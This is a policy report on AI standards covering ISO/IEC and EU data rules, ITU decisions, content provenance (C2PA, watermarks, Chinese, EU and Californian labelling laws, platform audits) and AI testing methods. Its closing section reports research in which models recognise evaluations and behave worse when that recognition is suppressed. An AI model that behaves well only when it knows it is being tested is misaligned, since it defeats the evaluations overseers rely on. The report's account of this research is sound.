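The Chinese official who said that "relevant EU institutions" had adopted the standard was probably referring to CEN and CENELEC, which are private associations, not EU institutions. When they adopt an ISO/IEC text, their national members in 34 countries must publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. Adoption would be a notable success in spreading the text, but developers who followed it would not be presumed to comply with the AI Act unless the standard was cited in the Official Journal.

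The Act's data requirements also go further than ISO/IEC 5259-4. Under Article 10, developers of high-risk systems must use data that is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and must look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. To support this article, JTC 21 has been drafting separate European standards on dataset quality and bias.

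ISO/IEC 5259-4 could still gain some legal effect in two ways. First, JTC 21 could make part of it a requirement in one of its own standards. If the Commission then cited that European standard, developers who relied on it would have to follow the Chinese-led text on those points. Second, a developer could present its use of ISO/IEC 5259-4 to a regulator as evidence of good practice, though the regulator could find that evidence insufficient. The official who called the standard an important reference for compliance may have meant only this second use.

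### The ITU's decisions in November 2026

SC 42 has a possible rival in the ITU, where governments vote directly. The ITU's member states met in Doha in November 2026 for the conference they hold every four years to elect its leaders and decide what it will work on. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that they agreed to promote secure and interoperable uses of AI and to support international AI standards that make communications more efficient and resilient. They also promised to help developing countries build AI skills. The published priorities give the ITU a mandate to continue and extend its work on AI in networks, but they don't give it power to approve models or set safety limits for their developers.

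The ITU's work on AI rests partly on Resolution 214, which its members adopted in 2022 after proposals from the United States, Canada and European countries. In 2026 the United States proposed narrowing this mandate considerably by replacing "artificial intelligence" in the resolution with "super intelligence", removing references to shared concerns, and barring ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics. In *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion piece on CircleID, the telecommunications consultant Anthony Rutkowski argues for keeping the resolution. He describes the joint proposal from China, India and Vietnam as modest, along with those from the African, Arab and European groups and Australia.

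The American proposal fits the country's wider reluctance to let UN bodies govern AI. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay were the only countries to vote against a UN scientific panel on AI (AP, 2026). But the United States has not given up its posts in the ITU. Its candidate, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, won a second term as secretary-general unopposed, and the other four elected leaders come from Bahrain, Japan, France and Estonia. Alexander (2026), a former American official, writes in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* that Europe and the Trump administration cooperated at the ITU despite their strained relations. China won seats on the ITU's council and its radio regulations board, but none of the five top posts.

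The United States therefore seems to have chosen to stay in the ITU while trying to keep AI regulation out of it. That makes sense for a country whose companies lead in AI and whose national member runs SC 42. Counting standards would not reveal this form of influence, because its success would mean that certain texts were never written.

Whether the attempt succeeded is not yet public, because at the end of November only authorised ITU users could read the provisional text of the conference's Final Acts. Of the 179 member states that attended, 158 signed the Acts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The ITU's announcement uses the term "AI" throughout its priorities, which suggests that the proposed name change failed, and does not mention a ban on governance work.

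## Standards for tracing AI-generated content

Content Credentials, the main technical standard for tracing AI-generated images and video, came from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). It records verifiable information about where a file came from and how it has changed. Large AI companies were using it before ISO began work on its own edition and before Europe and California required such tracing. China wrote a different standard and made it compulsory in 2025. Companies outside China now largely agree on the format, but AI-generated images on social media may still appear without a visible label.

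### How a file carries its history

A Content Credential, or manifest, is a signed record that is usually stored inside the file. It contains statements, called assertions, such as "an AI model created this image" or "someone adjusted the colours". C2PA defines a standard set of assertions, and companies can add their own.

The program that makes the record, such as an image generator, then ties these statements to the picture. It runs the image through a hash function to get a short number. Changing one pixel gives a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can find a second image with the same one. The program stores the image's hash in an assertion, hashes each assertion, and lists those hashes in a summary called the claim. It then signs the claim with a private key. In simplified form, with H as the hash function:

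image hash = H(image)

claim = H(assertion 1), H(assertion 2), and so on

signature = Sign(private key, claim)

Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If a forger changes the picture, it no longer matches the image hash. If the forger also updates the hash, the assertion that contains it no longer matches the claim. If the forger updates the claim as well, it no longer matches the signature. The forger could replace the whole record, but could not sign the new one with the original signer's key.

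Trust therefore depends on who signed, as C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, states explicitly. The signer is normally a camera or a program, and the core format does not identify the person who used it. A certificate ties the signer's public key to a name, and C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities that may issue such certificates. A C2PA white paper (2025) describes a second list, for services that add a trusted time stamp to each signature. The time stamp lets people confirm a signature after its certificate has expired.

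When someone opens the image in an app that supports the format, the app finds the latest manifest and checks the signature, the time stamp and whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. It then checks the assertions and the records of any earlier files that went into the image, and finally checks the image against its hash.

An image can pass all these checks and still mislead. An unaltered photograph of a staged scene would pass, because C2PA does not assess whether content is true. A camera can also sign a picture it did not take. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer used the multiple-exposure mode of its Z6III camera to get a valid signature on such a picture.

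### One image from prompt to post

When someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded street, OpenAI's software attaches a manifest with an assertion that an AI model created the image. It also adds an invisible watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels that a detector can recognise.

She opens the picture in Adobe Photoshop, adds some people and saves it with Content Credentials switched on. Photoshop checks the first manifest, records the result, and stores that manifest in the new one as the history of an "ingredient". It then hashes and signs the edited image. The original pixels are not in the file, so a viewer can no longer check OpenAI's hash and has to rely on Photoshop's record that it was valid.

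Next, she crops the picture in an app that does not support the format. The app may delete the manifest or leave it with a hash that no longer matches the picture. If she later reopens the picture in Photoshop and saves it again, Adobe's new signature implicitly covers the crop, although no record describes it.

Finally, she uploads the picture. Many platforms compress and resize uploads, which may discard the manifest. Ordinary handling can also remove it before the upload. Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, found that saving an AI-generated video to a laptop before uploading it to another platform was enough to remove the data. A screenshot also omits the manifest, since it copies only what is on the screen.

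A watermark can survive these steps because it is part of the picture. Another way to recover the history is a fingerprint, a number calculated from the picture's general appearance, so that a resized copy has nearly the same fingerprint as the original. Software can use either one to look up a copy of the manifest in an online database, if somebody stored it there. Without that copy, a watermark may show only that a particular company's AI made or altered the picture.

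Watermarks can also fail when someone alters or photographs an image. EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification service for European public broadcasters, found that the detector for Google's SynthID watermark missed a Google AI image after someone photographed it on a screen. Heavy compression or filters can also prevent detection. In July 2026, Reuters found that Meta's detector missed some of the company's own images after cropping, one of the most common edits people make before sharing a picture.

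### Who controls Content Credentials

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, a company that authenticates photographs, founded C2PA in February 2021. It is a project of the Joint Development Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. A steering committee of large companies directs it. Google, Meta and OpenAI later joined the committee. TikTok followed in July 2026, according to C2PA, days before the new rules in Europe and California took effect.

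C2PA also decides which signers to include on its trust list. A company that wants a trusted certificate has to put its product through C2PA's conformance programme. Anyone can use the specification without paying royalties, and a small company can sign files with its own certificate, but an app that relies on C2PA's list will not show that signature as trusted. National delegations have no vote on the list.

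ISO's version of the specification will be ISO 22144. The work went to a committee on document formats rather than to SC 42, the AI committee. DIN, Germany's national standards body, dates the project to October 2024 in *Authenticity of information*. ISO's members had a full draft to consider by January 2025. Despite the fast-track procedure, DIN still listed it as a draft in July 2026.

One reviewer's response suggests that a formal body may change little in a text that is already complete when submitted. ASIS&T, an association of information specialists, voted against the draft, but in *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* it called the details fine and asked ISO to check which versions of other standards the draft cited. Another ISO project, on adding Content Credentials to PDF files, was already citing ISO 22144 as the formal version in 2025. This fits ITIF's argument about the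 power of a good first draft, though C2PA also brought working products. A country that wanted a different design would have had to argue against software that Adobe, Google and OpenAI had already released.

ISO approval would still be useful to C2PA, because governments find it easier to cite an international standard than an industry group's specification. Approval would probably not give ISO control of the trust list, since ISO can publish a format without approving each company that signs files.

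### China's compulsory labels

China's internet regulator wrote its rules first and had a standard ready to accompany them. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025, together with GB 45438-2025, a mandatory national standard on how to label such content. A translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* shows that the regulator itself proposed and manages the standard.

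AI services must add a label that people can see or hear. Asia Growth Partners' *AI Generated Content Labeling Measures* lists forms such as a notice on an image, a sign in the opening frame of a video, and a spoken message or distinctive rhythm in audio. The height of the text on an image must be at least 5 per cent of the length of the image's shortest side, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Downloaded files must keep the label. A user can ask for a copy without it, but must then accept responsibility for labelling, and the service must keep a record for at least six months.

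The file's metadata must also identify the content as AI-generated and include the provider's name or code and an identification number. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. The standard reserves space for data that would protect the record from tampering but does not require a digital signature. A Chinese metadata record is therefore easier to forge than a C2PA manifest from a trusted signer.

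The Chinese rules partly make up for this by giving platforms more duties. A platform must check each upload's metadata and label the content if the metadata identifies it as AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform must label it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds only technical traces of AI, it must label the content as suspected of being AI-generated. The platform also adds its own details to the metadata when it passes the file on. Someone who strips the metadata therefore still has to get past the platform's detector, although such detectors make mistakes.

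### Europe's marking duty and code of practice

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date, and since 2 December to older ones (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Since August, organisations that publish deepfakes have also had to disclose them. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Garina's *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (2026).

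The Act does not name a format, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026. The European Commission has accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance. The code asks for most images, audio and video to carry both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Ordinary text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, or no marking if it is shorter than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

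The code never mentions C2PA, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, argues that no other technology meets the code's description of signed metadata. IPTC has a stake in this claim because Content Credentials use its vocabulary to describe how a file was made. But Freshfields also notes that existing standards already cover this part of the code.

No watermark has a comparable position. Google has persuaded other companies, including Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI, to work with it on SynthID, so *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) could present it as more than a Google product. But Meta uses its own watermark, and someone with an unfamiliar image may have to try several companies' detectors. The code gives companies until 2 February 2027 to fix this. They could, for example, build a shared detector or put readable information in each file showing which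 detector to use.

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). Adobe, ByteDance, Midjourney and xAI were not on the list. Companies that don't sign can use other methods, but they have to convince national authorities that these are adequate.

### California's law

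California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and an amending law, SB 1000, came into force on 30 September. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the act had covered only AI systems with more than a million monthly users, but now covers almost any publicly accessible generator of images, video or audio.

As far as technically feasible, a provider must put a hidden disclosure in each file, listing the provider's name, the AI system and version, the time and a unique identifier. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. Providers must also offer a free tool for checking whether their AI made a file. They no longer have to offer users a visible label.

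From 1 January 2027, California requires large platforms to look for provenance data in uploads and show users what they find. Makers of cameras and other recording devices have duties from 2028. The platform duty covers data that follows "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body". C2PA describes itself as a standards organisation and would probably qualify, but publication by ISO would make this harder to dispute. An industry specification could thus gain legal force without the legislature naming it.

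| | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking duty applies from | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | 2 August 2026, amended 30 September |
| Hidden mark | Metadata; watermark optional | Machine-readable mark; the code asks for signed metadata and a watermark | Hard-to-remove disclosure that works with recognised standards |
| Visible label | The AI service adds it | The publisher adds it to deepfakes and some text | The AI service need not add one |
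| Platforms' duties | Check uploads, label them and add metadata | Generally none under Article 50 | Find and show provenance data from 1 January 2027 |

### Whether one file can satisfy all three

A single image could meet all three sets of marking rules, but it would need the visible label and metadata that China requires, a C2PA manifest with the details that California requires, and a watermark. On an image of 1,024 by 1,536 pixels, the text of the Chinese label would have to be at least 52 pixels high. Customers elsewhere would probably object to a label that large, so most companies have a reason to make a separate version for China.

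The formats can also interfere with each other. A C2PA hash normally covers the file's other metadata, so the generator has to write the Chinese fields before it signs. When a Chinese platform later adds its own details, as the rules require, the hash will no longer match unless the platform signs a new manifest. Without one, the file could look tampered with even though both organisations followed their own standards.

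Marking a file correctly would also meet only some of the legal duties. The company would still have to provide a detection tool in Europe and California, and a European publisher would have to decide whether a picture was a deepfake that needed a visible label.

### What audits found on social media

In 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded the same AI-generated video to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was synthetic, and its notice was hard to find, according to *Platform Transparency Falters* (2025). Most of the others stripped or ignored the video's metadata.

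In a larger test that autumn, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Pinterest did best, with 55 per cent. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, and Indicator found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

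For a second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Besides C2PA manifests, some companies use a simpler metadata field, defined by IPTC, to mark a file as AI-generated. The table combines the audit results in Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* with the explanation in IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*.

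| Platform | Share labelled | Which marks it appeared to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA manifests, but not Meta's IPTC field |
| Pinterest | 67% | The IPTC field and OpenAI's manifests, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's manifests, but not Meta's IPTC field |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's IPTC field |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | The IPTC field, but not C2PA manifests |

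LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised the marks of two of the three AI companies. If each AI company's tools supplied about a third of the files, that alone would explain why both platforms scored 67 per cent. Pinterest missed Google's manifests because Google used a more complex version of the C2PA specification than OpenAI did. IPTC recommends that AI companies put both a manifest and the simpler field in every file. This would take little effort and would prevent many of the failures without any change by the platforms.

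Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, yet its meta.ai service did not appear to add C2PA manifests, and Instagram did not appear to read them. A company can therefore help direct a standard without fully using it in its own products.

Every platform except Instagram improved between the two audits, but the audits used different mixes of files, so the rise in scores measures progress only roughly. Neither audit measures how much of all AI-generated content gets a label. The true rate is probably lower, because Indicator used tools from companies that had promised to mark their output, and someone trying to deceive people would avoid those tools or strip the marks. Indicator also counted visible labels and could not always tell whether a platform had deleted the data. Adobe's Andy Parsons, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only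 internally.

In August 2026, just after the new laws took effect, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for detection tools from 13 AI companies. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised all the images from its own AI. Older systems had until December to comply with EU law, but California's law already applied to companies with more than a million monthly users.

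### Models that add no mark

The hardest gap to close is that people can choose an AI model that doesn't mark its output. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can usually delete the code that adds a manifest or watermark. The resulting image has no false signature to detect, and the missing manifest doesn't show that it is AI-generated, because billions of ordinary photographs don't have one either.

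During the drafting of the European code, WITNESS (2026) argued that deceptive users would face "zero friction" under the proposed rules. It wanted developers to build marking into the model during training, people who adapt the model to preserve the mark where they can, and hosting sites to ensure it remains. The final code instead softened its requirements for model-level marking.

California went further. From 2027, sites that let Californians download AI models must not knowingly offer a system that does not add the required disclosures, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The duty covers only knowing violations, and people can keep using models they have already downloaded or get them elsewhere. Developers don't have to look for violations, but if a developer knows that an identifiable licensee has removed the marking, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. The licensee then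 has 96 hours to comply or stop using the system.

Marking authentic photographs could help where marking AI images fails, which is why California's law also covers cameras. If most news photographs had a trusted signature, an unsigned one would deserve more suspicion. But C2PA rightly does not want people to distrust everything that lacks a manifest. Older phones and many small publishers produce authentic pictures without one, and a witness to police violence may remove the data to stay safe.

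### What leadership achieved and what needed a law

C2PA's founders shaped the format that companies use outside China. They had a specification ready when generative AI became popular, and they made it free to use. AI companies adopted it before any Western law required them to, though some may have done so because they expected the laws, which were under discussion for years. Legislators could then refer to recognised standards instead of inventing a format. Lawmakers in Brussels and Sacramento would have found it much harder to ask for signed metadata without an agreed format.

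The same leadership helped viewers much less. A common format benefits the companies that exchange files, but a platform has to do the work of finding and showing a label, and may lose some engagement if users like a post less knowing that AI made it. After years of public promises, the five platforms in Indicator's first audit labelled only a third of the posts tested.

The timing in 2026 suggests that the laws mattered. Meta and TikTok released public detectors that summer, and around 190 organisations had signed the European code by the end of July. According to Indicator, some companies committed to watermarking only after the laws took effect. More American states are following California. Gonzalez reports in Compliance Week that Washington state plans similar requirements from January 2027. Repeating Indicator's audit after California's platform duty begins would better test whether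 the laws matter, especially if the audit compared what users see inside and outside the state.

ByteDance's products are the clearest sign that companies follow the rules of each market. In China, its services must use the labels in GB 45438. Abroad, TikTok's detector checks for C2PA metadata and invisible watermarks, and TikTok now helps to steer C2PA. So neither standard has displaced the other, even within one of China's largest technology companies.

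## Standards for testing AI systems

Developers and governments rely on tests, called evaluations, to find out whether a model is dangerous. No formal standards body has yet agreed on a complete method for testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities. Government institutes, companies and non-profit groups each use their own methods, and seemingly minor differences between methods can change the results a great deal.

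### What a testing standard has to fix

Suppose a government wants to restrict any AI model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. A standard would have to specify at least seven things before two laboratories could run the same test for this ability.

| Choice | Example | What can go wrong if testers choose for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Ability to break into a network alone | One laboratory tests attacks, another tests knowledge of hacking |
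| Tasks | 50 practice networks that nobody has published | The model may have seen the answers |
| Access | The model with its safeguards switched off | Refusals hide what the model can do |
| Setup and effort | Named tools, a memory, two days per attempt | A weak setup understates the model's ability |
| Scoring | Only a complete break-in counts | Laboratories treat partial success differently |
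| Uncertainty | Ten attempts per network, with a margin of error | Luck decides close cases |
| Threshold | Restrictions apply from five networks | A score has no consequence |

The kind of access testers need depends on how people will use the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train away its refusals, so its abilities without safeguards matter most. If a company keeps the model on its own servers, testers also need to know how well the safeguards work.

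When a model passes every test, it is easy to overlook the uncertainty about its failure rate. If a model misbehaves with probability *r* on each independent attempt, the probability that it never misbehaves in *n* attempts is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*. A model that behaves well in all of 100 attempts could still have a failure rate of about 3 per cent. If customers gave it 10,000 similar tasks a day, it might misbehave on 300 of them.

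### One model, two scores

The clearest evidence on test setup comes from ARC-AGI-3, which measures general ability rather than safety. It is a collection of simple puzzle games from the American non-profit ARC Prize. A model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. To score well, it must also finish without using many more moves than a person would. No government uses ARC-AGI-3 as a threshold, but ARC Prize publishes its methods in unusual detail.

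A model taking the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark needs software, called a harness, to show it each frame of a game and carry out its moves. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) objected that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest part of the record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, as its own products do, the score of its GPT-5.6 Sol model on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. ARC Prize replied that it left out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

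By September, ARC Prize was publishing results for both kinds of setup. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores for OpenAI's new model of 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one adapted to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure. The table below compares three models from later in the autumn. The standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the adapted scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* does not label the setups, but its figures for the OpenAI and Google models match Faisal's adapted scores.

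| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

If a law imposed extra duties on models that scored 80 per cent or more, it would cover all three with the adapted setup but only Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard one. Even Fable's score is close to the threshold, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had reported 79 per cent for the same model in November. Fable also ranks first with the standard setup, while Astra does with the adapted one. A committee choosing between the setups would face something like the format game. All three companies would gain from a common test, but each could calculate in advance which version suited it.

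A common harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions, but the adapted setup is usually better for a safety threshold, because a criminal or a customer would use the model with its best available software. Testers who relied on the standard score would have underestimated Gemini 4 Argon by almost half.

With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score also depended on its reasoning setting, rising from 17.5 per cent at low effort to 62.7 per cent at maximum. With the adapted harness, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting. ARC Prize has a written policy that no run may cost more than $10,000, but the cheapest of the 12 published GPT-6 Astra runs cost $17,332. The scores would presumably have been lower if the testers had stopped each run at the limit. The same policy says that ARC Prize reports a single run rather than an average, so the adapted harness's scores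 of 99.9 per cent at high effort and 98.6 per cent at maximum effort may differ only by chance.

### Who writes the methods

Formal standards for testing AI are still mostly general. A joint group of SC 42 and the ISO and IEC committee for software engineering develops them. In 2025 it published a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, which explains how to apply established software testing methods to AI. It was also working on documents about generative AI and red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. None of this work provides a test that a dangerous model would fail.

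NIST is trying to influence the formal standards bodies through its "zero drafts" project, in which it collects public comments, writes a preliminary text and offers it to one of them. In July 2025 it published an outline for a standard on AI testing. This approach fits ITIF's emphasis on first drafts. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models itself, and in January 2026 NIST issued draft voluntary guidance on running automated benchmarks and reporting the results.

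CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, at the same time as its British counterpart. Japan founded one a few months later. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as technical government bodies that test advanced models for risks such as cyber, chemical and biological misuse. None had regulatory powers. Funding was about £100 million for the British institute up to 2030 and $10 million for the American one in 2024 and 2025. Critics quoted in the paper thought the institutes might duplicate the work of standards bodies or be too close to the companies whose models they tested.

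Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has gained influence by giving away software. In May 2024 it released Inspect, a program for building and running tests. An Inspect test has a set of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model works on them, and a "scorer" that marks the results. Other institutes and several AI companies use Inspect, so a test written in one country can run in another. It is becoming a de facto standard, though no committee has voted on it. However, users still choose their own tasks, tools and budgets, so two laboratories using Inspect can get very different scores.

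MLCommons, an industry and university consortium known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, has gone further in defining a complete test. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 hidden ones, covering 12 hazards that include violent crime, child sexual exploitation, hate, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. Other AI models judge the answers, and the tested system gets one of five grades. For most grades, MLCommons compares the system's rate of bad answers with that of reference models. A "good" system, for example, has between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate. These grades are easy to understand, but a "good" system is only about as safe as the models available for comparison.

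China is the only one of these countries with a national testing standard that contains pass marks. Its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published requirements for generative AI services in February 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 text, a company must have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 of these, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it should answer.

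These numbers make the Chinese test easier to enforce than a general duty to manage risk, but they are not very precise. A service that gives acceptable answers 89 per cent of the time on average has about a one in six chance of reaching 90 per cent on 1,000 questions, so it might pass on the second or third attempt. A single pass mark also treats all failures alike, so a service could explain how to make a nerve agent and still pass if it did well on the other 999 questions.

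### A joint test in ten languages

The AI safety institutes formed an international network in November 2024, later renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Before its first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model as a "proof-of-concept" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They wanted to learn how several countries could run one test and interpret its results.

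The network's next exercise compared how well models followed safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, with six other participants, according to the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that the testers chose two open-weight models and ten languages and translated 6,000 prompts. They also used more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and gave the models 40 tasks to carry out as cyber agents.

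The languages included English, French and Mandarin, as well as Kiswahili and Telugu, for which developers have much less training data. The translated prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. An AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language also reviewed the answers.

The judges did not always agree, and the AI judge's reliability varied with the language and the type of harm, which makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers in one language and 50 are unsafe. If the AI judge catches all 50 but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones, it will report about 98 unsafe answers. The model will seem almost twice as dangerous in that language as in one where it gives just as many unsafe answers but the judge makes no mistakes. Without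 human reviewers, the testers could mistake the judge's errors for unsafe answers from the model.

The participants concluded that they needed translations that fitted local culture, better-tested instructions for the AI judge and clearer guidelines for the human reviewers. The last point suggests that the reviewers too had applied different standards. For example, a model may first refuse to explain a fraud and then describe enough of it to help someone commit it. Some reviewers would class that response as a refusal and others as help, even if they all spoke the same language.

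A third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which plan and use tools as well as answer questions. The International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The participants were more interested in problems of method than in ranking the models. With agents, even a safe outcome can be hard to interpret. An agent that never transfers stolen money may have refused, or may have failed to work out how to use the bank's website, so testers have to read the record of its actions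 to find out which.

Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on “Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains”* says the exercise was meant to "seed a common approach" to multilingual safety testing. That is less than a standard, but the exercises gave Singapore and Kenya a practical role in shaping methods, which they could not have gained by testing on their own. The United States and China, which have the most capable models, were less involved. The United States helped lead the pilot but is not named as a participant in the later two exercises in the network's accounts or in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. China is not a member of the network.

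### What counts as unsafe

Governments agree on several of the dangers despite their political rivalry. CAISI's priorities are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, issued in September 2025, also warns of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. For everyday services, TC260's requirements and AILuminate's hazard categories both cover discrimination, privacy and intellectual property.

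The tests differ most clearly in their political content. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, runs the benchmark whose "content safety" category worried Wong and Fedasiuk. The category includes territorial sovereignty, historical issues and major national policies. Wong and Fedasiuk argue that China has so far treated model safety mainly as protecting the regime.

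Under TC260's requirements, violations of "core socialist values" include undermining national unity and the socialist system. A model also has to discuss China's political system, history and culture acceptably rather than refuse every political question, because the questions that a service should answer include some on these subjects.

American testing also involves politics. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Much of it covered risks that any country might worry about. For example, when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. But CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated what it considered inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often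 as the American ones did. An answer that repeated Beijing's position on Taiwan could therefore raise a model's score in a Chinese test and lower it in an American one.

The two political tests differ in their consequences. A Chinese company must satisfy the authorities before it offers a generative AI service to the public, while CAISI's evaluation was advice to potential users. But both governments have put their own view of political truth into what they call a safety or security test. An international committee could probably agree on how to test whether a model helps with chemical weapons, at least if it kept the most sensitive tasks secret, but it is very unlikely to agree on how a model should answer questions about Taiwan.

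People can also agree on a heading but disagree about what belongs under it. "Harmful manipulation" in the European code and "social safety" in Chinese guidelines could both cover a model that spreads false rumours during an election or an emergency. To compare the results, testers would need to see the questions and the marking rules. CAISI's report gives outsiders more to examine than most Chinese tests do, because companies in China generally write their own question banks and don't publish them.

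### Tests that wear out

A test stops distinguishing between models once they all score close to the maximum, which specialists call saturation. ARC Prize listed OpenAI's leading model at 7.78 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 on 9 July 2026 and its successor at 99.95 per cent on 2 September, 55 days later. Part of the rise came from an adapted harness, but the successor still scored 62.7 per cent with the standard one. The ballot that starts an ISO or IEC project takes 12 weeks, so a proposed standard that named ARC-AGI-3 as its test could have become useless before the committee agreed to write it.

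Contamination occurs when a model's training data included the test material, or something very like it. The score then measures memory as well as ability. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the ARC Prize Foundation reports leading scores only on hidden puzzles for this reason. But testers must send those puzzles to a company's servers to test its model. ARC Prize requires companies not to keep the data, but still calls the set "semi-private" because some of it could leak over time.

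Keeping the answers secret does not entirely solve the problem. In 2025 ARC Prize's staff saw Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think name the correct colour for each number in an older kind of ARC puzzle, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. The model had evidently learned a lot about this type of puzzle, which could give it an advantage on new ones even if it had not seen their answers.

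Another problem with safety tests is that a model may behave well only when it recognises one. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for people. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily change its behaviour, but there is some evidence that this happens. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its behaviour got somewhat worse.

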